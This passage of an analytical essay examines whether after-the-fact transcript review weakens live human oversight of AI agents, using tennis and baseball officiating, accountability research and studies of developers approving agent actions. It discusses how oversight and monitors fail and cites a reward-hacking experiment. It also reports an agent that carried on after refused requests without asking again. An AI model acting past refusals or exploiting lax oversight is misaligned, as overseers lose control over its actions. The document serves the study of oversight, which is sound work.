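| 80% of both | 84% | 16% |

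In the third row, review makes her safer but leaves nearly half of the agent's harmless actions waiting until morning. An employer might then decide the agent is not worth running overnight. In the last row, her standard is the same as without review, though she has less reason to read closely.

A change as large as the one in tennis would affect the overseer's decisions far less, because she can already tell most harmful actions from harmless ones. If a wrong approval became 22% worse relative to a wrong refusal, she would stop about 87% of harmful actions and 19% of harmless ones. An overseer who finds the agent's work hard to follow would shift more, as the less skilled tennis officials did.

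A stopped agent can't always pick up where it left off. If an engineer halts an agent halfway through merging duplicate records, the database may be left in a state that neither the old software nor the new can use. An auction bid that an overseer blocks may be worthless an hour later. These cases are closer to a stopped rally in tennis, which can't be resumed from the same position. An engineer who has had to clean up after such a stop may hesitate to stop an agent again.

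Hawk-Eye measures where the ball landed whichever way the official called it, but a transcript records the result of an agent's action only if the engineer approved it. When she refuses a deletion, the reviewer sees only the proposal and the refusal, and has to work out what would have happened. He will therefore find it much easier to recognise a harmful action that she let through than to tell a justified refusal from a needless one.

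After-the-fact review could push an overseer to refuse more or to approve more. If the reviewer blames her for the harm he can see, she has a reason to refuse more, especially when he can't undo it. Tennis officials changed their standard most in that situation. But if her manager counts every refusal as lost work, she gets no credit for preventing a disaster, because it looks the same as a false alarm. She then has a reason to approve more, even when the action is a payment that nobody can recover.

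A reviewer could reduce the imbalance by running refused actions on a test copy of the database. If a refused deletion would have removed customers with recent orders, the test shows that the refusal was right. But a test copy can't show how a customer would have reacted to an email or whether a stranger would have returned a payment.

A wrong call is also more likely to be corrected if the person it harms notices it quickly. In tennis and baseball, that player knows at once and can challenge the call. A colleague who arrives in the morning to find the agent's job unfinished will also complain straight away, and somebody will restart it. But a customer whose account has disappeared may not notice for weeks, and by then the company may have overwritten the backup. So even when both errors are repairable in principle, a wrong refusal is more likely to be repaired than a wrong approval, which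 gives the engineer another reason to refuse when she is unsure.

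## Becoming more careful because decisions will be graded

The morning reviewer can use the transcript to restore deleted accounts, but it also shows him that the engineer approved their deletion. If he holds this against her, she has more to lose from a careless approval than she did before anyone read transcripts, which gives her a reason to scroll up and check. Psychologists have studied this pressure for decades and found that it makes people more careful under fairly narrow conditions, and that it can also make their decisions worse.

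### Having to answer to someone

Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, define accountability by who must answer to whom, for what, under which rules, and with what consequences. For example, the engineer might answer to the reviewer for her approvals, under a rule that she must look at what a command will delete before approving it, and lose a bonus if she doesn't. Changing any part of this arrangement can change how she behaves.

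Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect on it, or makes it worse. Tetlock and Mellers cite some studies in which accountable people judged probabilities better and paid more attention to evidence against their own view, and others in which they kept investing in failing projects, let irrelevant details distract them, or avoided risk indiscriminately. Philip Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that "most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice".

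Accountability helps only when people expect to answer to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know, and when they don't feel pressure to defend what they have already said or done. They also need to know they will be held accountable before they see the evidence. Tetlock found that people in this position often criticise their own reasoning in advance, looking for the objections a sceptical listener might raise.

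When people know what their audience wants, supplying it is easier than being more careful. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise what was acceptable to the people they answered to over what was accurate.

The engineer can still open the query result if she learns at the start of the evening that a reviewer will ask about her approvals, but if she learns it the next morning, she can only defend herself. If she knows that unfinished jobs annoy him, or assumes so without being told, she can please him by approving more. In four studies with 1,445 crowd-workers, reported in *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, Liel and Zalmanson found that many followed wrong AI recommendations on simple image-classification tasks. They attribute this partly to social pressure, because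 organisations treat algorithms as legitimate authorities.

Knowing that her decisions will be reviewed may also make her stick to a bad plan. By the time the agent proposes the deletion, she has already approved the merge and many smaller steps, so refusing now could look like admitting that she should have asked questions sooner.

### Judging the decision or the result

A reviewer can grade how the engineer made her decision, for example by asking whether she checked which accounts the command would delete. Researchers call this process accountability. In outcome accountability, he grades the result of her decision, such as whether any customers lost accounts they were using.

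When harm is rare, the outcomes of an engineer's approvals are weak evidence of how carefully she reviewed them. If 2% of the agent's proposed actions are harmful, an engineer who approves everything unread will still be right 98% of the time. If the reviewer checks what 100 of her approvals led to, there is a 13% chance that he finds no harm. For the attentive engineer in the earlier worked example, the chance is about 68%. So neither a clean result nor a single harmful approval would show whether she had read what she approved. A process review of the same 100 approvals could show that she hadn't, provided that the log records whether she opened the relevant files.

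People also manipulate results. Tetlock and Mellers describe division managers at the food company Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose from one year to the next. The managers produced steady growth by changing the timing of shipments and prepaying for services, at a cost to the company.

Process accountability has a different weakness. People may go through the required motions mainly to impress their superiors. An engineer whose reviewer checks that she opened each file can open every file without reading it. Tetlock and Mellers therefore consider combining process and outcome accountability, using results to check whether the procedure still does any good.

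### Accountability and automated aids

An automated aid can make people worse at noticing what it fails to report. *Automation*, a report to NASA by Skitka, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights. Half had an aid that announced events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, but failed to announce six events out of 100. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid gave a wrong instruction. Students followed it 3.92 times on average, although they knew that the gauges were always accurate and the aid was not. They also underestimated the aid, thinking it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%.

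In a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, participants showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability and automation, lists the experiment among those in which accountability improved performance.

Professional pilots were harder to influence. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave them simulated flights with opportunities for the same kinds of error. Making some of the pilots accountable had no significant effect on performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. The researchers compared these groups only afterwards, so the difference may be because conscientious pilots both feel more accountable and check more. The experimenters' instruction may have added little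 because pilots already answer for their flying throughout their careers. Telling an experienced engineer that someone will read the transcript might likewise change nothing if she already feels responsible or doesn't believe anyone will.

Recent experiments with AI address the question less directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. It cites *Bias in the Loop*, an experiment in which 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had extracted from companies' greenhouse gas reports. Participants were less likely to correct the AI's errors when a correction took extra effort. So if the engineer must write a justification for every refusal but can approve with a click, a measure meant to make her accountable also gives her a reason to approve.

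Overseers may not be able to shift more blame onto an AI than they could onto a human adviser. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), 633 participants judged people who had followed or ignored advice from a human or an AI, and could spend points to punish them. Participants shifted slightly more responsibility onto a human adviser than onto an AI, but they punished people no less for following a human's advice than for following an AI's. The study tested selfish choices, so people might judge an honest mistake at work differently.

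A more direct test is under way and runs until December 2027. *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (2026) is a registered experiment on whether holding people accountable for an AI forecasting tool's errors changes how much they rely on it.

### Umpires whom cameras graded

Baseball has a long record of grading umpires' calls without correcting them. Before players could challenge calls, an umpire's ball or strike call was final. From 2001, cameras from the company QuesTec recorded pitches in some ballparks, and the league compared the umpires' calls with the recordings after the game. If more than 10% of an umpire's calls disagreed with QuesTec, other umpires reviewed his work on video and in person. After a poor assessment, he could miss a promotion or a play-off assignment, or lose his job.

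*Strike Three* (Parsons, Sulaeman and colleagues, 2011) used this arrangement to study racial bias. It found that umpires called fewer strikes when the pitcher's race or ethnicity differed from their own, but mainly where umpires received little scrutiny. Because 11 of the 30 ballparks had QuesTec and umpires rotated among ballparks more or less at random, nearly all of them worked both with and without the cameras (Parsons and colleagues, 2007, the working-paper version).

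The working paper covers 1.13 million called pitches from 2004 to 2006. Without cameras, a pitch was 0.63 percentage points more likely to be called a strike if umpire and pitcher matched. With cameras, it was 0.35 points less likely, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. The bias was small, since about 32% of all called pitches were strikes. It also disappeared at well-attended games and on pitches that could end the batter's turn.

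An umpire with this kind of bias changes his threshold for calling a strike depending on who is pitching. If the finding is right, the cameras led umpires to use the same threshold for everyone. The data did not include where each pitch crossed the plate, so they cannot show whether umpires also became better at telling balls from strikes. Parsons and colleagues also acknowledge that umpires may take more care when a call is more important, which would reduce an unconscious bias even without fear of punishment.

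In two later papers reviewed by Baseball Prospectus, other economists dispute that the bias existed. Hamrick and Rasp examined more than 13 million pitches from 1989 to 2010 and found no significant sign that the match between umpire and player mattered more under less scrutiny. Tainsky, Mills and Winfree found a bias of about half a percentage point in a simple comparison, but it disappeared once they allowed for each pitcher's and umpire's usual rate of called strikes. Parsons and colleagues had also allowed for this, but with separate rates for ballparks with and without QuesTec.

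Separate rates are reasonable if pitchers and umpires behaved differently in front of the cameras, but a finding that depends on this choice is fragile. The samples behind it were also smaller than they look. Mills notes in a comment on the review that Black umpires judged only about 2,550 pitches by Black pitchers from 2004 to 2008. One umpire, Laz Diaz, called about a tenth of the pitches judged by minority umpires, and the two research teams classified his race differently.

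There is better evidence that the cameras changed calls in general. According to Baseball Prospectus, all the studies found more called strikes in ballparks with QuesTec. But a change in pitching could explain the increase, even if umpires became stricter. The pitcher Tom Glavine, who relied on pitches near the edge of the strike zone, said he had been told that umpires at his home ballpark wouldn't call those pitches strikes for fear of poor grades, so he changed his style. Other pitchers may also have begun to throw closer to the middle.

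### Better umpires, fewer strikes

Grading works only if the people being graded see the results. Mills (2017) recounts in *Umpire Analytics* that the league sent umpires a disc with data from their games, but some never received theirs, and the umpire Jerry Crawford said he threw his away. In 2009 the league replaced QuesTec with Zone Evaluation, which gave umpires a detailed online report after each game.

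FanGraphs reports that between 2008 and 2025 umpires' accuracy rose by 13 percentage points on pitches inside the strike zone and by seven on pitches outside it. It is hard to say how much of this is due to accountability. Umpires also learned from the reports where they were going wrong, which might have helped even if nobody else had seen the reports. Younger umpires also joined the league, and no unmonitored ballparks were left to compare with.

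Grading can distort the work it measures, as it did when Major League Baseball tightened its grading of umpires in 2025. Sports Illustrated's *Yes, MLB’s Strike Zone Is Shrinking* explains that the league had forgiven errors within two inches of the edge of the zone and cut this allowance to three-quarters of an inch. Umpires' overall accuracy reached a record 92.83%, but they became less accurate on pitches inside the zone. By late May, they had called strikes on 4.95% of the pitches outside the zone that they had to judge, down from 6.17% a year earlier.

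Overall accuracy could rise because about 68% of the pitches that umpires judge are outside the zone. An improvement of 1.22 points on those pitches adds 0.83 points to overall accuracy, while the 1.7-point fall on pitches inside the zone subtracts only 0.54. An umpire who leans toward "ball" when he is unsure therefore gets a better score, even if he sees no better than before. FanGraphs points out that if umpires kept leaning further that way, the extra missed strikes would eventually outweigh the gain.

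### A grade that rewards approving everything

Harmful actions are much rarer than strikes, so a single accuracy score would distort an AI overseer's decisions far more. Suppose the reviewer knew the right answer to every request and graded the engineer on the share she got right. The figures below use the earlier example, in which 2% of actions are harmful and a miss is 50 times as bad as a false stop. The last column totals the losses from her errors, counting each false stop as 1.

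| The engineer | Harmful actions stopped | Harmless actions stopped | Accuracy score | Loss per 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reads closely and limits losses | 84% | 16% | 84% | about 3,100 |
| approves everything unread | 0% | 0% | 98% | 10,000 |
| reads closely and aims for the best score | 17% | 0.2% | 98.2% | about 8,300 |

The engineer who serves the retailer best gets the worst grade. Reading carefully can raise an engineer's score by at most 0.2 points over reading nothing, and only if she then lets most of the harm through. An engineer who wants a good grade would therefore be sensible to stop reading, and accountability would have caused the inattention it was supposed to prevent.

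Grading misses and false stops separately avoids this, as does weighting each error by the damage it does. Both methods require the reviewer to find enough harmful actions to calculate a rate, and to work out which stops were justified.

### Reviewers who know how it ended

Reviewers often know that something went badly wrong before they start reading. People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was, which is called hindsight bias. The reviewer found the column of recent orders within minutes, but he already knew that customers had lost their accounts. The engineer had no particular reason to look at that column among everything else the agent had printed.

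Even an ideal overseer will approve some harmful actions. If the engineer in the worked example follows the best rule perfectly, approving only actions with less than a 1 in 51 chance of harm, she still approves about 31 harmful actions in every 10,000. The warning signs will seem obvious to the reviewer when he looks at one of them, and he may conclude that she should have seen a 1 in 4 chance of harm when the evidence supported only 1 in 100.

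Baseball's cameras measure where the ball went, and the answer is the same whether or not the batter later scored. Hindsight is more of a danger when a reviewer must judge whether a risk was reasonable. Tetlock and Mellers warn that holding people responsible for what they couldn't foresee is unfair and demoralising, and encourages them to play safe or inflate their scores. A reviewer could guard against hindsight by grading the engineer's decision before learning what happened next, with harmless approvals mixed in among the harmful ones.

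Grading on results also weakens the incentive to read. If the engineer expects blame for every harmful approval, however carefully she made it, reading closely protects her only when she spots the harm, while refusing always protects her.

### Stopping too much to stay safe

An overseer who fears blame more than her employer fears the damage will intervene too often. Suppose a miss is 50 times as bad as a false stop for the retailer, but the engineer expects so much trouble over a miss that she treats it as 500 times as bad. If she pays the same attention as before and chooses the threshold that best suits her own interests, she stops 98% of harmful actions but also 56% of harmless ones. A reviewer who looked only at the harm that got through would think she had become an excellent overseer, even though the retailer's loss rises from about 3,100 to about 5,700 per 10,000 actions.

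An overseer can also protect herself by escalating, that is, pausing the agent and asking a colleague or manager to decide. This is sensible if the colleague knows more than she does, but defensive if she already knows what to do and wants the log to show that someone else decided. Defensive escalation resembles deferring to the reviewer, except that she defers because she expects the reviewer to settle the case or repair the damage, and escalates defensively because she expects the reviewer to find fault. If she sent half of the agent's requests to a manager, the manager would soon have no time to read them properly either.

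Tetlock and Mellers describe mutual fund managers who seek safety in numbers by making the same forecasts as everyone else, on the theory that nobody can fire them all. Overseers could similarly learn which requests their colleagues approve and approve the same ones. Their decisions would then be easy to defend, but a team of five overseers would provide little more judgement than one.

Blame can make people less cautious. US intelligence agencies faced angry criticism for a miss when they failed to predict the attacks of 11 September 2001, and later for a false alarm when Iraq turned out to have no weapons of mass destruction. An overseer who has just heard complaints about a needless stop may start approving actions she should refuse, until a disaster brings complaints that she approves too much.

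### The video that managers seldom watched

A company can record everything its overseers do without holding any of them accountable. In March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the operator had spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down toward the centre console. A television show was streaming to her account throughout the drive. She looked down six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it.

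The NTSB could time these glances because a camera inside the car had filmed her. Uber banned phone use at the wheel, an offence that led to dismissal. It told investigators that managers spot-checked the video at random, but it could not document how often because it kept records only when it found an infraction. It also said the checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible infraction.

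Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers reviewing video identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had examined this operator's video before the crash. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode and had recently received a performance award, which Uber based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

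This case shows that recording people is not enough to keep them attentive. It can't show that she relaxed because of the camera, or that more frequent checks would have made her watch the road. The camera may have influenced her, since she put her phone out of its view. But the NTSB doesn't say that she meant to hide it, and the video still clearly showed her glancing down.

Uber had also removed the person most likely to report her. Until autumn 2017, two people rode in each test car, one behind the wheel and one to record notable events. Uber then gave both jobs to one operator to run more cars. According to ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack*, the NTSB concluded that managers rarely reviewed operators' behaviour, although they could, and that removing the second operator made this weak oversight worse. If managers watch the video mainly after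 a colleague complains, an operator who always drives alone has little reason to expect them to watch hers. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, nine months after the crash, it put two people in each car again.

An engineer who oversees an AI agent alone at night is in a similar position, because nobody is there to notice that she has stopped reading. Random checks would cover her shifts even if nobody complained, and they needn't be frequent to catch a persistent habit. If she works 250 shifts a year and each has a 1% chance of being reviewed, the chance that at least one is reviewed is 92%. At the 0.02% coverage that Anthropic's monitors have for some kinds of traffic, it would be about 5%.

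## What is known about people overseeing AI agents

Most research on people who oversee AI agents concerns software developers, who were among the first to use agents at work. Many of them watch the agents little and approve nearly everything. It is much less clear to what extent they do this because they or someone else can check the work later.

### Developers who check the result afterwards

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never chose to look at its reasoning text. Instead, they set limits beforehand, worked out a plan with the agent, and reviewed what it produced. When they did check on an agent during a run, they usually just glanced at it or were reacting to a sign of trouble, such as an unusually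 long run.

The researchers hypothesize that the developers had split their work into small tasks, which an agent finished so quickly that there was little to watch. This fits usage data in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reports that Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The interviews suggest other reasons. Agents sometimes gave confident but wrong accounts of what they were doing. Watching may also have been less worthwhile because redirecting an agent in the middle of a task often failed, so developers had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

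The prospect of later review may have contributed, but these interviews can't show whether it did, because all the developers could review the work afterwards and there was no group without review to compare them with. Developers also chose small tasks partly to make the results easier to test, so planning for review may have led to short runs, which left little to watch. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, so their habits may not be typical.

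Unlike the retailer's engineer, these developers reviewed their own agents' work. A developer who reads the agent's code an hour later instead of watching it work has only postponed the job. If the code isn't yet in use, that is safer than relying on a colleague to check it.

However, the postponed reading was often superficial. Developers skimmed, treated the agent's plan as a record of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was right, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, because the lines "looked legit". Another gave the same request to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, although two models can make the same mistake. Others were stricter. One developer, whose code had to work with other people's systems, read and approved every line.

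A year later, Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 people who used agents in software work and surveyed 115 (*Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026). Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 69% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary, 52% checked the result at the end, and 40% let agents run with little monitoring. Respondents could choose several answers. These answers suggest that people are more involved while agents run than the earlier interviews indicated, but people can interrupt an agent without watching it continuously, and they may overrate their own care. One interviewee said they had three hours to deliver some work, read none of the code and tested it afterwards. The later test made it possible to skip reading the code, but the interviewee gave the deadline as the reason.

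### Approving almost everything

Claude Code originally asked users to approve each action, but let them turn these requests off. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they were still monitoring the agent actively. That is plausible, but interrupting is also the main way to stop the agent once approval requests are off. The interruption rate is weak evidence of how often users prevented harm, because the most common reasons for interrupting were that Claude needed missing information or corrections (32%) and that it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

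Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users who read each request carefully could still approve 97% of them if almost every command were harmless, so Anthropic also tested people with a clearly dangerous command.

A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a dangerous command. Most testers approved it, and 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

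These results don't establish whether the testers became worse at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones or more willing to approve, because the published figures don't include how often they refused harmless commands. If they refused 3% of harmless commands early in a session, the same as the overall refusal rate in ordinary use, their sensitivity (d′) started at about 0.93. If that rate was still 3% after 50 requests, their sensitivity had fallen to 0.24, whereas a rate of 0.5% would mean it hadn't changed and they had only become more willing to approve. A rate of 0.9% would fit a third possibility, that they read about 30% of requests as carefully as before and approved the rest unread.

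The results also call for caution because the testers had no real project to protect, those who got through 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers from the start, and Anthropic used the results to support a product decision. It replaced most approval requests with an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands, and made this check the default for many users in August 2026. A growing number of people who use Claude Code therefore no longer approve each step, and are asked mainly when the check blocks something and the agent can't find another way.

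### Tests that could not have revealed the defect

Overseers can do a lot of checking without checking what matters. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied checks in two, and passed them despite a hidden defect in the other two. The researchers told participants that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

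One task was to calculate how much a member owed. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the code would show the full charge still owed instead of a zero balance.

The study has results for 71 attempts at tasks with a hidden defect. Participants went beyond the compulsory checks in 65 attempts, but their tests produced evidence that could reveal the defect in only 35. In five of those 35, they didn't recognize what the evidence meant. They fixed the defect in 28 attempts overall. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failed attempts that had a confidence rating.

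Overseers took 10.8 minutes on average when they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they didn't. When they fixed it, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, probably because they were reading or thinking. Measuring attention by keystrokes might therefore make the more careful overseers look idle.

Participants saw their results after the first three tasks, then did three more. During those, they had reason to expect to see their results again, so the experiment is some of the closest available evidence on the effects of grading.

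| Tasks with a hidden defect | Before seeing any results | After seeing the first results |
|---|---|---|
| Did more than the compulsory checks | 33 of 36 | 32 of 35 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 15 of 36 | 20 of 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 of 36 | 19 of 35 |
| Fixed it | 10 of 36 | 18 of 35 |

After seeing the results, participants checked about as often as before, but more of their checks were useful. Their average confidence barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09. One participant who had failed a task suspected a trap and checked more thoroughly. But everyone saw the results, so there was no comparison group, and practice alone could explain the improvement. Dissanayake and colleagues also used small tasks with planted defects, which were much harder to find in some tasks than in others.

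A visible failure seems to have made people more careful only briefly. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when the task came right after one in which the agent's code had failed the checks, but in 1 of 11 cases when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

### People who read the record

People who review transcripts later can tire of the work, though a live overseer who counts on them may imagine them fresh and interested. In a study by Faas and colleagues, eight university tutors read an AI learning assistant's conversations for three months. They found the work repetitive, and one eventually did not want to read any more. A tutor passed some decisions on to teaching assistants because the form allowed only two answers. Another noticed that they had called something a problem in one conversation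 and taken the opposite view in the next. After the researchers added features such as comments on the tutors' feedback, all but one tutor reported a greater sense of mastery, but the tutors still doubted that their work affected the assistant.

The study had no live overseer, so it can't show how after-the-fact review affects one. It does show that people who read transcripts later can also lose interest, particularly if their reading seems to have no effect.

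People who review agents' code may also become less careful. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of changes that AI agents proposed to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on the code fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of those reviews. Reviewers also took longer to respond, which the researchers attribute to a growing queue. In the same projects, approval of changes written by people fell, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general.

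Better code could explain much of the drop in comments, since a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has less to say. The agents received updates during the study, and Yu and colleagues, who see the drop as evidence of less careful reading, did not directly measure the quality of the agents' work. The reviewers also saw the code before anyone merged it, so they could still prevent harm. That makes their role closer to a final live check than to after-the-fact transcript review, though someone watching the agent at work might rely on either in the same way.

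Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents weakens the abilities it requires, because people who delegate their work get less practice at it, lose track of what the agent is doing, and become worse at recognising when to step in. They draw on earlier research into automation and AI use, including studies of people who were not overseeing agents, and report no new measurements. If they are right, an overseer's sensitivity might decline over months even if she never expects a later review.

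Their argument also suggests that careless approvals could affect the agent. If a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, a tired overseer's click counts as positive feedback, and the agent may learn to write summaries that are easy to skim. An overseer who approves a doubtful action because someone will review it later would also give the agent misleading feedback, unless the company corrects the training data after the review.

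Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors to see whether overseers catch them, rotating people between tasks, and auditing past decisions. They note that these measures work even when an overseer's judgement has declined. That holds for the errors an audit finds, but an overseer who counts on the audit might read less carefully before it happens. They also warn that employers could use such monitoring to assess staff.

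### Backups, sandboxes and undo

There is little evidence on whether people watch less closely when they can undo an agent's actions, and most of it is self-reported by developers. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% said they were more likely to grant permission when an agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment, often called a sandbox. Three interviewees said they paid less attention there. A sandbox limits the damage but doesn't assess the agent's actions, so these developers can't have been deferring to its judgement. They seem to have both accepted more risk and read less.

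Other developers remained cautious even though they had a way to recover. One relied on backups and on Git, a program that stores earlier versions of files, but still questioned requests to delete things and preferred to delete them personally. More than half of the respondents wanted permanent records or audit logs. The survey didn't test whether having such records would make them less careful. One respondent wanted agents confined to selected folders and tools so that they wouldn't need constant attention.

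Most agent actions appear reversible. Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million tool calls by agents built on its models, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But Claude judged each call separately, so it could have missed harm that several calls caused together.

Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission requests show whether an action can be undone, and how. If people responded as the threshold rule predicts, only their standard for approving the action would change. But they could also stop reading once they saw that the action could be undone. In that case, labeling a permanent action as reversible would be worse than giving no label, because the overseer would check it less carefully.

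A "checkpoint" can be a saved version to return to or a point where the agent waits for approval. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment on the second kind by Zhou and colleagues, in which 48 participants preferred confirming steps along the way to confirming only at the end. This preference doesn't show whether they caught more errors.

### An experiment nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have varied whether people overseeing an AI agent expected a later review. *Looks Fine to Me* showed all its participants their results. The registered experiment on an AI forecasting tool will vary accountability, but its participants will take advice from the tool rather than supervise an agent as it acts.

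*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) varied the outcome of an audit in an experiment on AI agents. Some agents saw a record that labelled a teammate's cheating as accepted, and others saw the same record with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat. The agents were doing the work rather than overseeing it, so the experiment can't show how a human overseer would react.

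*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested whether people behave differently when another safeguard exists. Participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions, some of which went beyond what the user wanted. Those who decided on every action approved 40% of the excessive actions they were asked about, while those who had first written rules for the agent approved 67%. Having rules may have made people feel safe enough to read less, but the experiment can't show that the rules caused the difference, because the rule-writers were asked only about actions that their own rules had sent to them and so judged a different mix of requests.

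A direct test could adapt Anthropic's by telling one group of testers nothing about later review, a second that a colleague would repair any damage they let through, and a third that a colleague would grade their decisions. Each tester would see dangerous commands and harmless ones that look alarming, and could approve each one, refuse it or leave the decision to the colleague. If 13.6% of people in the first condition and 8% in the second would refuse a dangerous command, the experiment would need about 480 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

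If real overseers are as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, expecting mistakes to be repaired later can't do much more harm. The testers let through 86 out of 100 clearly dangerous commands, so complete inattention would add only 14. Grading overseers' decisions could help far more. With overseers who already catch most harmful actions, expecting later repair could do more harm than grading could do good.

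### Where the comparison with sport holds

The best evidence on how people react to correction comes from sports officials, but their work differs from overseeing an agent in ways that matter for only some of the findings.

Hawk-Eye can check a line call by measuring where the ball landed, but whether an agent should have deleted a file may depend on what its user meant. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests testing overseers with planted failures, whose right answer is known in advance. It also suggests having people judge real past cases with enough time and resources, then comparing their verdicts with what overseers catch under a normal workload. Because those verdicts can still be wrong, the improvement of baseball umpires under grading is a good guide only for actions that are plainly harmful or harmless. The tennis officials' change of standard should apply to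 a wider range of actions, because it requires an overseer to know only which of her mistakes a reviewer is likely to notice and repair.

Officials also make mistakes often enough to learn from them. Tennis officials got about one in seven close balls wrong, and their standard still took more than a year to change fully. An overseer who sees a harmful action once a month may never learn from experience what the reviewer catches. She will act on what her employer tells her or on a guess, so her standard could change on the first day or not at all. Loafing, however, doesn't depend on frequent errors. People in the simulated chemical plant checked less when they had a partner, even though the automation never failed.

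The most encouraging result from football, that experienced referees seem to have saved effort safely, applies less well to transcript review because the referees learned of their mistakes within minutes. The retailer's engineer learns of hers the next day, if at all. If the extra care people take after a visible failure really does fade after one success, the news may not change her behaviour for long. Cricket's problem of doubtful no-balls that nobody decided does apply to transcript review. It arose because the third umpire looked only at some deliveries, and most transcript review is just as selective.

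When an overseer refuses an AI agent's request, the agent may try something else instead of challenging the refusal the way a tennis player can challenge a wrong call. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which then stopped asking and carried on. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Baseball umpires may have leaned toward calls that players were more likely to challenge if wrong. That finding applies to an overseer only if somebody complains about her mistakes, because otherwise the reviewer has to find them unaided.

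Tennis officials also had their mistakes shown to a crowd, and the embarrassment seems to have limited their shift toward mistakes that could be repaired. An engineer whose colleague quietly restores some accounts may shift further, and a developer who reviews his own agent's work has no audience. Because private review is less embarrassing, it should also do less to make people careful, unless the employer attaches consequences to it.

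The later reviewer may be an AI. Overseers might still change their standards, as tennis officials did when a machine corrected them. But the officials knew that Hawk-Eye was accurate to within a few millimetres, whereas overseers seldom know what an AI monitor misses, and it may miss the same well-disguised actions that they do. It is also unclear whether people prepare to justify themselves to a program as they would to a sceptical colleague. Baseball umpires were also scored by machines, but they had reason to care because the league acted on the scores. If nobody acts on an AI monitor's findings, the monitor gives overseers little reason to read more carefully.

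## Whether two checks catch more than one, and how to arrange them

Adding a later review to live oversight reduces harm if three conditions hold, each of which can fail: the live overseer oversees the agent exactly as she would without a reviewer, the reviewer notices problems that she misses, and he finds them early enough to undo some of the harm.

### How much harm remains

In the worked example, the attentive engineer lets through 15.6% of harmful actions when nobody reviews the transcript. Suppose all harmful actions do equal damage and a reviewer repairs 80% of the damage from those she lets through. If she keeps the same standard of evidence for refusing an action, 3.1% of the harm remains. If she relies on him and demands stronger evidence, she lets through 41.9%, and 8.4% of the harm remains. Review still nearly halves the harm, but the benefit is about 40% smaller than if she had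 kept her standard.

The result is much worse if she expects more repair than she gets. If she counts on 80% and the reviewer manages only 30%, about 29% of the harm remains, nearly twice as much as with no review at all. If m₀ is the share she lets through without review and m₁ the share she lets through with it, a review that repairs a share r leaves m₁(1 − r). It reduces harm only if

r > 1 − m₀/m₁.

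With 15.6% and 41.9%, the break-even repair rate is about 63%.

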